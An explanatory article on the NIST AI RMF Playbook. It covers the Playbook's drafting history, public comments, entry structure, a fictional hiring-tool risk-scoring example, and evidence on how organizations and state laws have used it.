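# The NIST AI RMF Playbook

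## What the Playbook is and how it was drafted, 2022 to January 2023

The NIST AI RMF Playbook is a free online guide to managing the risks of artificial intelligence. It accompanies the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in its first full version on 26 January 2023. The framework lists 72 outcomes for organizations that build, buy or use AI. For each one, the Playbook gives a short explanation, suggested actions, questions to answer in writing and a reading list. Both the framework and the Playbook are voluntary. NIST (2022) says organizations may borrow "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as fit their case, and on the Playbook's front page NIST describes it as neither a checklist nor a set of steps to follow in full.

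NIST is a non-regulatory agency in the Department of Commerce, so it can recommend practices but not enforce them. In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed it to write the framework. According to NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the agency consulted through a formal request for information, a concept paper, two drafts and three workshops, and wrote for organizations of every size and sector. NIST calls its readers "AI actors", meaning anyone with a role in the life cycle of an AI system, such as a designer, deployer, evaluator or operator.

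### The framework and its Core

The AI RMF has two parts. Part 1 covers how to think about AI risk and what makes a system trustworthy. NIST describes a trustworthy system as one that is reliable, safe, secure, transparent, explainable and accountable, protects privacy, and manages harmful bias. Part 2, the Core, lists outcomes, and the Playbook follows that list item by item.

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) groups outcomes into four functions. Govern covers the whole organization, including its policies, responsibilities, training, risk culture and dealings with suppliers. The other three usually apply to particular AI systems. Under Map, an organization works out what a system is for, where it will run and whom it could help or harm. It should then know enough to make an initial decision on whether to go ahead. Measure covers testing the system before deployment and regularly afterwards, and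 recording the risks that nobody can yet measure. Under Manage, the organization decides which risks to treat first and with what resources, and plans how to respond to incidents and recover from them.

Each function divides into categories, and each category into subcategories, which are the numbered outcomes themselves. A count from the Core's tables gives these totals:

| Function | Categories | Subcategories | An example, in paraphrase |
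|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 6 | 19 | The organization has mechanisms for keeping an inventory of its AI systems (Govern 1.6) |
| Map | 5 | 18 | It has defined, assessed and documented its processes for human oversight (Map 3.5) |
| Measure | 4 | 22 | It has evaluated fairness and bias and documented the results (Measure 2.11) |
| Manage | 4 | 13 | It can switch off a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use (Manage 2.4) |
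| Total | 19 | 72 | |

Measure 2 alone has 13 subcategories, as many as all of Manage, because it covers the characteristics of trustworthy AI more or less one at a time. NIST expects most users to start with Govern, then move to Map, and then to Measure or Manage, but it allows any order and any selection of outcomes. It also wants organizations to repeat the work for as long as a system is in use.

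Map 1.5 shows why an organization might want a companion to the Core. Its whole text there is "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." Risk tolerance is how much risk an organization is prepared to bear in pursuit of its aims. A hospital buying diagnostic software would learn from Map 1.5 that it needs a documented tolerance, but not how to set one or what to do with a system that exceeds it. The matching Playbook entry, in NIST's *Map*, has six suggested actions. The hospital could start from the rules that already bind its sector, set levels of tolerance and assign oversight to each level, and fix a maximum above which it will not deploy a system or will retire it early. The entry deliberately gives no number. NIST explains in its *Playbook FAQ* that it kept the suggestions "specific but not too granular" so as not to prescribe.

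### The August 2022 draft

NIST released the first draft of the Playbook in August 2022, together with the second draft of the framework. The draft Playbook covered only the Govern and Map functions. A NIST spokesperson, quoted in FedScoop's *NIST releases expanded artificial intelligence risk management framework draft* (2022), said the agency was working on the other two functions and that reactions to the early draft would help it finish. NIST requested comments by 29 September and held a workshop on 18 and 19 October. It asked readers how useful the Playbook was alongside the framework, whether organizations of different sizes could act on it, and how NIST might present it better. Five researchers answered all three questions in UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022).

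The agency also made promises about what would happen next. It would revise the framework from time to time, but the Playbook was to be the more dynamic of the two, and there would never be a "final version". Anyone could send comments at any time, and NIST would review and integrate them twice a year. The wording is not the same everywhere. On the Playbook's front page NIST promises updates "approximately twice per year", while the agency's main website has a looser formula, under which NIST will update the text in response to public comment "as needed". (The public list of changes stops at August 2023.)

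NIST also invited people to submit their own guidance. It would consider only resources that were publicly available on the internet. Those from for-profit companies had to be free, but non-profits could charge for theirs. These rules excluded paid commercial products but allowed submissions from the many standards bodies that are non-profits and sell their documents. This mattered to commenters such as ITI, a trade association of technology companies, which wanted NIST to add international AI standards to the Playbook even if it could not cite them in the framework, arguing that an online text is easier to update. NIST cautioned that although it might name a commercial product in its guidance, this would not mean that it endorsed the product or judged it the best available.

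### What commenters asked for, and what NIST did

NIST published the responses to the August drafts in November. *Comments on the 2nd Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* lists more than 70 respondents, including Google, Microsoft and the American Civil Liberties Union. Several commented on the Playbook itself and disagreed about the practical guidance it was meant to provide.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University judged the draft guidance not actionable enough (CSET, 2022). Its example was Map 2.1, the subcategory on defining the task that an AI system will support. The draft advised organizations, roughly, to define and document the system's learning tasks, which CSET said only restated the subcategory. It added that most of the documentation questions cover whether, or how far, an organization has done something, which is little help to a reader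 who wants to know how to do it. As examples of better guidance, CSET proposed sample benchmarks for judging a system's performance and a concrete metric for computing use, such as the number of floating-point operations, so that organizations could consistently track the environmental impact and other risks of large models. NIST's current text for Map 2.1 still offers that one suggested action, almost word for word.

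Other commenters were more favorable. The Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit that brings scientific analysis to policy, found the draft "generally actionable", but it called three suggestions too vague and asked for case studies of how real organizations had managed risk. One of the three, "Establish policies that facilitate inclusivity and the integration of new insights into existing practice," still appears unchanged in Govern 3.1 of NIST's *Govern*. The UC Berkeley group expected the guidance to work for organizations across a range of sizes. CSET was right about Map 2.1, but it had chosen an entry with little guidance. In the current text, Map 2.1 has one action, while Map 1.5 has six.

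People who manage risk inside companies objected that the draft's format did not suit their work. In *NIST AI Playbook Feedback*, Clark (2022), co-founder of the machine-learning assurance company Monitaur, liked the idea of a playbook for organizations "going from nothing to something", but wanted a spreadsheet in which each risk leads to one or more controls that do not overlap, so that an auditor asks for each piece of evidence once. He argued that Govern 6.1 and 6.2, as drafted, were in practice the same as Map 4.1 and 4.2, since all four concern third parties. NIST kept all four. It had already defended the repetition in its FAQ, saying that each category is meant to stand alone so that readers need not search the others. Khawaja (2022), chief information security officer at the health company Highmark Health, had nearly the opposite complaint in *AI RMF Playbook*. To him, the draft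 felt too much like a list of controls and too little like a playbook for planning and carrying out the work.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022) thought NIST had written for technologists and asked for separate versions, in particular one for lawyers and senior executives, who would have to carry out much of Govern. NIST kept one text for everyone and later added search tags by type of AI actor. The Chamber also objected to the phrase "when auditing an AI system", which began a documentation question in the draft of Govern 1.1. It argued that no settled technical standards for such audits existed and preferred "assessment". NIST removed the phrase and now asks whether the organization has reviewed the system for compliance with applicable laws, regulations, standards and guidance. It asks this twice in almost identical words, which supports Clark's point about duplication. Other parts of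 Govern still refer to audits.

Line edits of this kind fared best. Kaminski and Haugh (2022), in *NIST AI RMF Playbook Comments*, wrote from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organization in Virginia, and much of what they asked for is in the text today:

- The draft of Govern 2.1 recommended a "firewall" between the people who develop AI and the people who manage its risks. They feared that readers would take this to mean isolation, when the aim was an independent oversight team that still talks to the developers. The word is gone, and the entry now describes testers who are independent of developers and report through risk management or directly to executives.
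- They wanted Govern 1.2 to acknowledge that policies alone do not make risk management objective, because policies rest on metrics and tests. A sentence to that effect now appears, in language close to theirs.
- They asked for "and documented" at the end of Map 1.5, and those are now its last two words.

NIST did not adopt their request to add "foundation model", a model that can handle or adapt to many tasks, to the examples in Map 2.1. It is also uncertain whether their letter caused the changes that match it. Other people may have made the same points, and NIST's *Playbook Audit Log*, the public list of changes, gives dates and subcategories but no reasons. The log also shows a second round of edits in March 2023 that touched Govern 1.1 and 1.2, so those two changes could date from either round. Govern 2.1 is not in the March list, so the removal of "firewall" dates from January.

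NIST only partly adopted a more important correction. The UC Berkeley group noticed that the draft entry on assessing impacts, then numbered Map 5.2, mentioned the likelihood of an impact where NIST seemed to mean likelihood and magnitude. An organization that looks only at likelihood can overlook rare but catastrophic events. The group supplied a corrected paragraph with "and magnitude" in three places. NIST's current explanation has the phrase in one of the three, although the suggested actions below it cover both likelihood and magnitude. NIST has since renumbered the entry as Map 5.1, but the explanation still refers to the impacts "identified in Map 5.1", which is now the same entry. The group also proposed a new question for Map 1.1 about what perverse behavior a system's stated objective might reward, giving the example of a recommendation algorithm that learns to raise engagement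 by serving extremist content. NIST did not add the question, but it now suggests consulting human-factors and socio-technical experts about unanticipated purposes.

All three groups asked for a way to see more of the text in one place. CSET said the Playbook required too many clicks, and the Federation of American Scientists said it could not find passages again after reading them. In October 2022 NIST added a search function and made Govern, Map and the accompanying page of terms available as PDFs. It released a single PDF of the whole Playbook in August 2023.

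### The January 2023 release

Alongside AI RMF 1.0 in January 2023, NIST published revised Playbook material for Govern and Map and its first material for Measure and Manage. It asked for comments on the new material by 27 February. In its announcement, excerpted in OODA Loop's *NIST Makes Available the Voluntary Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), NIST still called the text the "current draft Playbook".

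The public had about six weeks in 2022, plus a workshop, to comment on the Playbook's Govern and Map sections, and NIST then revised both before it finished the framework. The public had about a month to comment on the Measure and Manage entries, after the framework was out. Those two functions contain 35 of the 72 subcategories, including nearly all of those on testing for safety, security, privacy and bias. NIST announced the first complete version of the Playbook on 30 March 2023.

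## What an entry contains: the complete version of 2023

The complete version of March 2023 has an entry for each of the framework's 72 subcategories. It appeared on the AI Resource Center, a website that NIST launched at the same time, where readers could filter it by function, topic and type of AI actor. Every entry has the same four parts. In its audit log, NIST lists the parts it had changed since January, and a count gives these totals:

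| Part of an entry | What it contains | Subcategories changed in March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| About | An explanation of the outcome | 10 |
| Suggested Actions | Steps toward the outcome | 19 |
| Transparency and Documentation | Questions to answer in writing, and documents to consult | 7 |
| References | Further reading | 8 |

NIST changed at least one part of 27 subcategories, and more than one part of some. It changed Govern most, in 11 of its 19 subcategories, even though the public had already commented on Govern in 2022. It changed 12 of the 35 Measure and Manage entries, which had just had their one month of public comment. It is unclear whether the other 23 drew few comments or NIST rejected the comments it received.

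In August 2023 NIST added the single PDF, search tags and a section for "crosswalks", documents that match the AI RMF to other standards and frameworks. It also changed the formatting. NIST's list of the August updates includes no changes to the guidance itself.

### Where the documentation questions come from

NIST borrowed many of the documentation questions from earlier sources. Most of these come, often word for word, from *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an accountability framework by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. The framework covers 31 practices under four headings (governance, data, performance and monitoring), with questions and audit procedures for each practice. One question, for example, is how an organization assesses whether its staff have the skills and training for their jobs. GAO tells auditors to collect job descriptions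 and training records, compare them with the skills the work requires, and interview managers.

NIST copied that question into Map 3.5 but left out the procedures. This helps explain why CSET found the questions in the 2022 draft of little practical help. GAO wrote the questions for people checking someone else's work and put the practical advice in the next column.

NIST took other questions from the *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community* (2020), a U.S. government guide for intelligence staff. It also drew on the World Economic Forum's *Companion to the Model AI Governance Framework* (2020), which the Forum wrote with two Singapore agencies for organizations that buy and deploy AI. Under each set of questions, NIST lists documents to consult, but it doesn't show which question came from which document, and it sometimes leaves out a source. For example,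 a question under Map 3.5 about whether staff can interpret a model's output and detect bias in data comes from the World Economic Forum guide, but NIST credits only GAO there.

### Govern 1.3 in full

Govern 1.3 is the entry on deciding how much risk management a system needs, given the organization's risk tolerance. NIST begins its explanation with the point that resources are finite, so an organization should direct them to the most important risks. To do that, it has to compare risks with one another. The typical method, according to NIST, is to estimate how bad an impact would be and how likely it is, combine the two into a score, and place the score on a scale:

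risk ≈ impact × likelihood

The five suggested actions build up this method piece by piece. In paraphrase, an organization should establish policies that:

1. define how it will measure a system's potential impacts, for instance through regular impact assessments at key stages of the system's life;
2. define how it will measure the likelihood and magnitude of those impacts;
3. define a scale for impact, which can be as simple as red, amber and green or can use simulations or econometric methods;
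4. set an overall way to measure risk for a system or its important parts, for instance by multiplying impact and likelihood;
5. place all its AI systems on the same risk scales, and recognize that both the risk and the tolerance for it may change over time.

Three documentation questions follow, on how measures of a system's performance inform decisions about risk tolerance, what policies keep its use within that tolerance, and how assessments of data security and privacy inform the same decisions. NIST adapted the question about policies from one of GAO's, replacing "its stated values and principles" with "organizational risk tolerance". GAO also has a more direct question about how far an organization has defined its risk tolerance for using the system, but NIST did not include it in Govern 1.3.

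The reading list has four items, including the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on model risk. The entry doesn't specify how many points a scale should have or what score is too high.

### A worked case: screening job applicants

Suppose a retail chain plans to buy a tool that scores job applications, passes the best ones to recruiters and rejects the rest. The company and all its figures are fictional.

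For Govern 1.3, it writes a short scoring policy. Impact runs from 1 (a brief inconvenience) to 5 (lasting or unlawful harm to many people). Likelihood runs from 1 (about a 1% chance in a year) to 5 (almost certain). The company will score the tool before purchase, after every update and at least once a year. Its first list has four risks:

- The tool treats women unfairly: impact 5, likelihood 3, score 15.
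- Recruiters fail to catch wrongful rejections: impact 4, likelihood 3, score 12.
- Applicants' files leak: impact 5, likelihood 1, score 5.
- Automatic replies go out a day late: impact 1, likelihood 5, score 5.

A leak of everyone's files now has the same score as late email replies, because 5 × 1 and 1 × 5 are both 5. If a leak would cost $10 million and has a 1% chance of happening each year, its expected cost is $100,000 a year. If late replies cost $1,000 a year, the leak's expected cost is a hundred times theirs. The scores don't reflect this difference because the formula treats an impact of 5 as five times an impact of 1, when here it costs 10,000 times as much. The UC Berkeley group had urged counting impact as well as likelihood, which helps, but on a five-point scale a rare catastrophe can still score the same as a nuisance. NIST allows other ways of combining the two numbers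 but does not mention this problem in Govern 1.3.

Since the Playbook sets no threshold, the company must also decide what each score means. It writes that it will not deploy a tool with any risk above 15, will require a named owner and a plan for risks from 5 to 15, and will accept anything lower. To deal with the leak, it adds a rule that every risk with an impact of 5 goes to an executive, whatever its score. Another company could set its limit at 8 or 20 and follow Govern 1.3 equally well.

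Map 3.5 covers human oversight. In the explanation, NIST stresses that organizations should distinguish the people who oversee a system from those who only use it. It also stresses that in high-stakes settings they should evaluate their oversight before deployment. The six suggested actions are to identify what needs oversight, set up oversight practices, develop training materials, involve the relevant people in realistic tests, evaluate whether the oversight works, and check that the overseers can understand the model's documentation.

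The company identifies automatic rejection as the feature that needs oversight. It names a senior recruiter who can restore any applicant, has that recruiter's team review a sample of rejections each week, and writes a training guide on the tool's known limits. To test this arrangement, it places 20 strong applications among the rejected ones, and the reviewers restore only 8. The company records the result, raises its rating for the likelihood that recruiters will miss wrongful rejections from 3 to 4, and changes the score from 12 to 16.

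The suggested actions for Map 3.5 address human oversight, but none of its four documentation questions is directly about it. Those questions cover staff roles, skills, training in interpreting output, and records of the system's development and testing. GAO has a practice on human supervision, with questions on how much human involvement is appropriate, what the procedures are, and whether staff follow them. NIST used none of the three for Map 3.5. A company that answered only the Playbook's questions could complete its paperwork for Map 3.5 without recording whether anyone can overrule a rejection by the system.

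For Measure 2.11, on fairness and bias, the company has to choose between measures of fairness. NIST names several, including demographic parity, which compares the share of each group that the tool passes, and equal opportunity, which compares the share of *qualified* people in each group that it passes. The company runs the tool on 1,000 old applications, after a panel of recruiters has judged which applicants were qualified:

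| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Passed by the tool | 180 (30%) | 80 (20%) |
| Qualified, according to the panel | 200 | 80 |
| Qualified and passed | 150 (75%) | 60 (75%) |

The tool treats men and women alike when measured by equal opportunity, but demographic parity shows a gap of 10 percentage points. The equal figures of 75% would also hide any bias in the panel's own judgment, such as undervaluing women's experience. NIST covers this possibility in its explanation, which distinguishes bias in data and algorithms from bias in institutions and in human thinking.

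NIST does not say which measure should decide the matter. It suggests that organizations define acceptable differences based on their policies, the law and ethical standards, and what they will do if a system exceeds them. The company sets a limit of 5 points on the difference in pass rates and commits in writing to suspending automatic rejection above it. The tool exceeds the limit, so the company raises the likelihood of unfair treatment from 3 to 4, which brings the score to 20. A specialist then looks for the cause, such as an input that acts as a proxy for sex. NIST's examples of proxies for demographic groups are credit scores and ZIP codes. The company also has people who use screen readers try the application form, because NIST suggests checking whether a design screens out disabled people.

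The entry has six documentation questions. One, from the U.S. Intelligence Community framework, is how often the organization should check that the system is still accurate and unbiased. The company answers "every three months".

Manage 1.2, in NIST's *Manage*, is the entry on which risks to treat first. It has only three suggested actions: assign resources according to risk tolerance, document how the organization set its tolerance and made its resource decisions, and review the tolerance as monitoring brings in new information. The company brings its scores together and ranks them:

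| Risk | First score | Score after testing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair treatment of women | 15 | 20 | Treat first; no deployment until the score is 15 or lower |
| Recruiters miss wrongful rejections | 12 | 16 | Treat second, with smaller caseloads and a repeat of the test |
| Leak of applicants' files | 5 | 5 | Executive reviews the security plan |
| Late replies | 5 | 5 | Ask the vendor to fix it; no further spending |

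After testing, the company can no longer deploy the tool under its own limit. Beside the table, the company records why the limit is 15, who will pay for the work and when it will review the scores.

NIST's wording could confuse the company here. Under Manage 1.2, systems with *lower* risk tolerances receive more oversight, which makes sense for a hiring tool. But Govern 1.3 describes risk tolerances as running from "negligible to critical", with critical meaning risks of irredeemable loss. Map 1.5 applies the same range to levels of risk, which is presumably what NIST meant in Govern 1.3 too. A company that rated its most dangerous system "critical" on a tolerance scale could conclude from Manage 1.2 that the system needed the least oversight.

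The documentation questions cover whether the organization has a risk management system, what security and privacy assessments it has done, and whether an existing governance structure could oversee its AI. They don't cover how the organization set its priorities, so they don't help with ranking risks.

### Faults in the design, and NIST's reasons

In its FAQ, NIST defends this design by saying that categories should stand alone, suggestions should not be prescriptive, and the Playbook is not a checklist.

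Much of the repetition exists because NIST wanted each category to stand alone. A question from the World Economic Forum guide, on whether the organization has a risk management system for deploying AI, appears in Govern 1.5, Measure 2.10, Manage 1.2 and Manage 1.3, and in slightly different words in Map 3.1. Someone who reads only the Measure 2 entries will still find it. But this does not explain why the question appears twice in the Manage 1 category, or why all four entries in that category have the same seven references.

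Using one category can also require guidance from another. In Measure 2.11, NIST suggests correcting bias by adjusting the data, the model or its results. In Govern 1.1, it warns that some corrections that rely on demographic information could conflict with laws against intentional discrimination. The retail chain would need that warning before adjusting women's scores, but the warning does not appear in the explanation or suggested actions in Measure 2.11.

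NIST reasonably says that the Playbook is not a checklist. The last entry in NIST's PDF starts on page 204, and few organizations could carry out everything before it. But that statement does not tell a reader where to start. Measure 2.11 lists 24 suggested actions in no stated order of importance, and some are of little use to a company that buys its software. The retail chain can compare pass rates, but only the vendor can "develop objective functions", the formulas that a model learns to optimize. The World Economic Forum guide is also voluntary and warns readers not to attempt everything in it, but it marks some considerations "Relevant only in limited scenarios" to help organizations prioritize. NIST could have done the same without turning the Playbook into a checklist.

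NIST's wish not to prescribe is a good answer to the complaint about thresholds, because a score of 15 would mean different things in a hospital and a shop. It is a weaker defense of the many actions that begin with "establish policies". Some repetition of the phrase is natural in Govern, which is largely about policies, but the entries differ in how much they say about what a policy should contain. Govern 1.4 lists 13 topics for a documentation policy, from the business justification for a system to a description of its training data, and an organization could easily turn that list into a template. Govern 1.3 offers only a formula and a few examples of scales, so the organization has to work out the rest. NIST could have been more specific there without binding anyone by adding a sample scale with a warning about equal scores.

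None of the three reasons explains why the questions in Map 3.5 and Manage 1.2 don't address the subject of their entries, or why Govern 1.1 includes two questions twice. One is the question on compliance. The other is about how far the organization has defined its regulatory environment, and the repeated version only changes "minimum" requirements to "applicable" ones. NIST changed the questions in Govern 1.1 in March 2023, so it may have added new wording and forgotten to delete the old. The August PDF and the current website both have the same four questions.

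## How organizations have used the Playbook since 2023

The clearest examples of Playbook use come from organizations that write guidance for others. An advocacy group, a university team and the makers of a compliance tool have all copied or adapted its suggested actions. Accounts from organizations that manage their own AI provide less evidence of its use. The City of San José and the software company Workday have both described in detail how they used the AI RMF, but neither mentions the Playbook.

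### Selections and adaptations

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a non-profit that campaigns for privacy and civil liberties, published one of the earliest adaptations. Winters and Fergusson (2023), in *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, listed 102 suggested actions from Govern and sorted them under five recommendations. A count of their lists gives these totals, with one action appearing twice:

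| EPIC's recommendation, in paraphrase | Actions |
|---|---|
| Follow legal and industry standards | 11 |
| Involve a wide range of people, including those the system affects | 13 |
| Set consistent standards for designing, testing and deploying AI | 26 |
| Keep risk management policies complete and up to date | 37 |
| Give staff the skills and resources to carry out the policies | 16 |

The five headings are easier to remember than Govern's 19 subcategories, but a company would still have 102 actions to consider and no advice on which to take first. EPIC also left out the subcategory numbers and separated some related actions. For example, "define reasonable risk tolerances" is under the first heading and "declare risk tolerances" is under the fourth. EPIC's purpose differed from NIST's, since it thought legislators should require many of the recommendations that the leading AI frameworks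 share.

EPIC published its list on 22 March 2023, eight days before NIST announced the complete Playbook. In EPIC's version, a documentation policy should cover 12 topics. NIST's current text has 13, and the extra one is "expected and potential risks and impacts", so a company that built its template from EPIC's list would have no heading for risks.

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman et al., 2025), by a team at UC Berkeley, adapts NIST's guidance for companies that develop large, multi-purpose AI models. For Govern 1.4, which covers documentation and transparency, it lists three of the Playbook's seven suggested actions and seven of its 13 documentation topics as "particularly valuable" for such models. The selected topics include training data, test results and dependencies on other systems. The profile leaves out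 the business justification and the contact details of the people involved.

Barrett and colleagues also addressed where to start, which NIST had left open. They chose nine high-priority steps as the minimum for anyone using their profile, such as setting thresholds for unacceptable risk and having testers attack a model to find dangerous capabilities. For Govern 1.3, where the Playbook has a scoring formula but no limit, they listed the Playbook as a resource but took their recommended actions from NIST's later Generative AI Profile, including setting minimum thresholds for approving deployment.

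### Entries as controls

Some compliance tools present the Playbook's entries as "controls", the term auditors use for safeguards whose operation they can check. For example, myctrl.tools' *GOVERN-1.4* reproduces all four parts of NIST's entry under the heading of a control. This is convenient for a company that already tracks its cybersecurity obligations in the same way, but the label doesn't make the guidance easier to audit. One action is to "regularly review the efficacy of risk management processes", and an auditor would still have to decide how often is regular and what counts as proof. In 2022 Clark asked NIST for controls that did not overlap, each with its own evidence, and copying the entries into a database does not provide that.

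*AI-GRACE* (2026) uses the Playbook in a method for turning a proposed use of agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) into requirements that engineers can build and test. It treats the Playbook as a set of actions to choose from according to circumstances, and combines it with two other sources. One is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organization. The other is the Cyber Risk Institute's version of the AI RMF for financial institutions, which has 230 control objectives with examples of suitable controls and evidence. An auditor would find the examples of evidence the most useful addition to what the Playbook provides.

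### Public bodies and companies

NIST's *Use Cases* page contains accounts from government, industry and academia of how they have used the AI RMF. NIST says it does not validate or endorse any organization's approach, so these are the organizations' own descriptions of their work.

In 2023, the City of San José, which serves about 970,000 people, graded itself on all 72 subcategories from 1 (no action yet) to 4 (established and constantly improving). It averaged 2.8 for Map, 2.3 for both Govern and Manage, and 1.7 for Measure. The city said its Measure score was low partly because it buys most of its AI, while many Measure outcomes concern technical development.

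The assessment led the City of San José to recommend a formal AI policy, staff training, ways for users to give feedback, and better evaluation of systems already in use. The city's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2024) took effect on 28 June 2024. The assessment may have contributed to the policy, but all four recommendations were already in the city's strategic plan, so the city might have written the policy anyway.

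San José called the framework a "great tool" but found the review "overly tedious and time-consuming". It gave virtually the same grades and comments to subcategories it could barely tell apart, such as Measure 1.1 and Measure 2.2, and suggested a shorter list. The Playbook explains each subcategory separately, so it might have helped the city distinguish them, but it would also have added a lot of reading to a process the city already found too long.

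Workday's *Using the AI Risk Management Framework* describes a similar comparison at Workday, which sells finance and human resources software. The company matched its existing controls to the framework's categories and subcategories and looked for areas to improve. It then wrote new guidelines for responsible AI, changed how it evaluates the risk of its products, and drew up a questionnaire for AI tools it buys. It also clarified separate reporting lines for AI developers and the teams that govern their work. The Playbook has similar advice under Govern 2.1, but Workday could have found the idea in many other places. Workday also had reasons to present its experience favorably, since it had supported the AI RMF throughout its development and uses the framework to show customers how rigorous its governance is.

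The endorsements that NIST collected in 2023 are even weaker evidence of use. Of the 21 organizations and individuals quoted, only the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US policy group, mentions the Playbook. It calls the framework and Playbook "a critical first step" and asks others to help NIST develop use cases. The Playbook is also listed in a catalogue of AI tools run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries. Users can describe their experience there, but the catalogue lists no use cases for the Playbook. Many companies may use the Playbook without saying so publicly, since they have little reason to publish their internal risk assessments.

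### State law

Some states have given companies a legal reason to follow NIST's guidance. Colorado's original AI Act, SB 24-205, recognized the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for an affirmative defense, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026). The accused has to prove an affirmative defense, which can defeat a claim even if the accusation is true. Colorado repealed and replaced the act in 2026. Texas has given weight to following NIST's Generative AI Profile.

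Legal weight given to the framework or a profile doesn't automatically extend to the Playbook. A company can achieve the framework's outcomes without following any of the Playbook's suggestions, and following many of them doesn't guarantee those outcomes. For example, the retail chain discussed earlier could write every policy suggested in Govern 1.3 and still fail to assess its hiring tool properly. The Playbook could help the company prepare its evidence, but to use a defense based on the AI RMF, the company would have to show that it had followed the AI RMF itself.

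### Evidence on adoption and effect

Surveys of the AI RMF can't show how many organizations use the Playbook unless they include separate questions about it. General figures on AI governance give some idea of where companies started. *Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of public disclosures for 2022, the year before NIST completed the Playbook. In that study, 76% of large companies reported AI ethics commitments, dedicated staff or public advocacy, but only 9% reported documenting their data and models, and 2% reported keeping an incident log. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, but the figures suggest that many found it easier to make commitments than to do the kind of work the Playbook describes.

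Simons and Broniatowski (2026), in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, used simulation to examine what happens after an organization starts using the framework. They gave a language model, GPT-5.5, the AI RMF and asked it to respond as one of four people at a consumer lender: a top executive, a line executive, a middle manager or the owner of an AI system. The lender used either a conventional model that scored loan risk or an AI assistant that helped staff assess applications. In each scenario, the person faced one of three problems, such as an apparent disparity in lending to a protected group. Simons and Broniatowski collected five responses to each combination, 120 in total, and used a language model to score them.

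All 120 responses received full marks for understanding the role, turning the framework into work for that role, and identifying who was responsible for what. But only 57 received full marks for "governance value", meaning that the work would improve how the organization saw problems, made decisions or corrected them. Only 22 also described a plausible way to reduce risk. The role made a large difference to governance value:

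| Simulated role | Responses with full governance value |
|---|---|
| Top executive | 30 of 30 |
| Line executive | 18 of 30 |
| Middle manager | 6 of 30 |
| System owner | 3 of 30 |

Simons and Broniatowski attribute this pattern to executives' authority rather than better reasoning. A system owner may notice a problem first but be unable to stop the system. Responses also met the standard for risk reduction more often for the scoring model (17 of 60 cases) than for the assistant (5 of 60), whose risks depended more on how staff used it.

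These results are useful for finding weak points but provide little evidence about the framework's effect. The scoring gave credit for connecting a problem to someone with the power to act, which is easier for an executive who already has that power. Every simulated employee had the framework, so there was no comparison group without it. A language model's judgment that a plan could plausibly reduce risk also doesn't show that the plan would lead to fewer unfair loan decisions at a real bank.

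Their advice to NIST is more directly relevant to the Playbook. They argue that a useful playbook would connect each activity to the decision it improves, the signal it produces, the person who interprets that signal, the authority needed to act, and the available corrections. In the hiring example, the recruiters' poor result in the oversight test is a signal, but it is of little use if the recruiters can restore individual applicants and have no way to reach an executive who can suspend automatic rejection.

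Every entry in the Playbook asks for documentation. Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving Governance Outcomes Through AI Documentation*, reviewed 37 proposed methods for documenting AI and 21 empirical studies of how documentation works in practice. The studies gave mixed support for the theory that documentation can inform users, help teams work together, prompt developers to think about ethics and reinforce good practice. Winecoff and Bogen warn that too much detail can overwhelm readers and too little can leave out critical information, and they advise organizations to be realistic about what they can maintain. Answering more of the Playbook's questions may therefore not always improve risk management.

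None of this research compares the harm caused by organizations that follow the Playbook with the harm caused by similar organizations that don't. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's database, *AI Risk Mitigations*, also lacks this kind of evidence. It lists 2,206 measures proposed in 47 documents, including the Generative AI Profile, but doesn't show which measures organizations use or how well they work.

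### What a claim to follow the Playbook shows

Since NIST leaves the choice of suggestions to the user, a company that adopts a red, amber and green scale from Govern 1.3 and ignores everything else could say "we follow the Playbook" without contradicting NIST. To make the claim checkable, the retail chain would need to keep records such as these:

- The date and version of the text it used, since copies such as EPIC's can differ from NIST's.
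- The subcategories and actions it chose, and its reasons for leaving out the others. ISO/IEC 42001 already calls for a documented rationale for the choice of controls.
- The evidence for each action. For Measure 2.11, this would include the test on old applications and the gap in pass rates that it revealed.
- The decision that followed, who made it and when. Here, the company would show that it kept the tool out of use while the risk score was over its limit.
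- Results after deployment, including pass rates, complaints, and rejections that recruiters reversed.

The Playbook suggests keeping some of these records, such as test results and monitoring plans under Govern 1.4. An outsider could ask the company for them by name.

Dotan and colleagues offer one way to assess such records. They turned the framework's subcategories into 60 statements, such as "We regularly evaluate and document bias and fairness issues related to this AI system". An evaluator scores each statement from 1 to 5 and must give evidence. The score depends on how much of the relevant guidance the work covers, how systematic and well resourced it is, and how many kinds of people contribute to it. Evaluators must also distinguish finding no evidence that a company does something from finding evidence that it doesn't.

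As an example, Dotan and colleagues compared two public documents from 2023. OpenAI's statement on its approach to safety rated low on coverage of NIST's risk areas because it addressed only performance and privacy. Duolingo's standards for its English test rated high, though they had gaps on environmental impact and third-party issues such as copyright. A company that writes policies but does little else may score high for Govern and low for the other three functions. Dotan and colleagues warn that this pattern may be a sign of "ethics washing", or using ethical language to cover poor practice.

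They expect evaluators to disagree, possibly by a lot, about what counts as good evidence. Companies also have an interest in grading themselves generously, which outside review can help counter. Workday has since obtained independent verification of its approach to the AI RMF. But even an impartial evaluator using this method would score the company's process, not the fairness of its AI. The retail chain could earn a 5 for how it evaluates bias while its tool still passed a smaller share of women than of men, so judging the tool would also require the pass rates.

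## No logged updates since August 2023, and the pending revision

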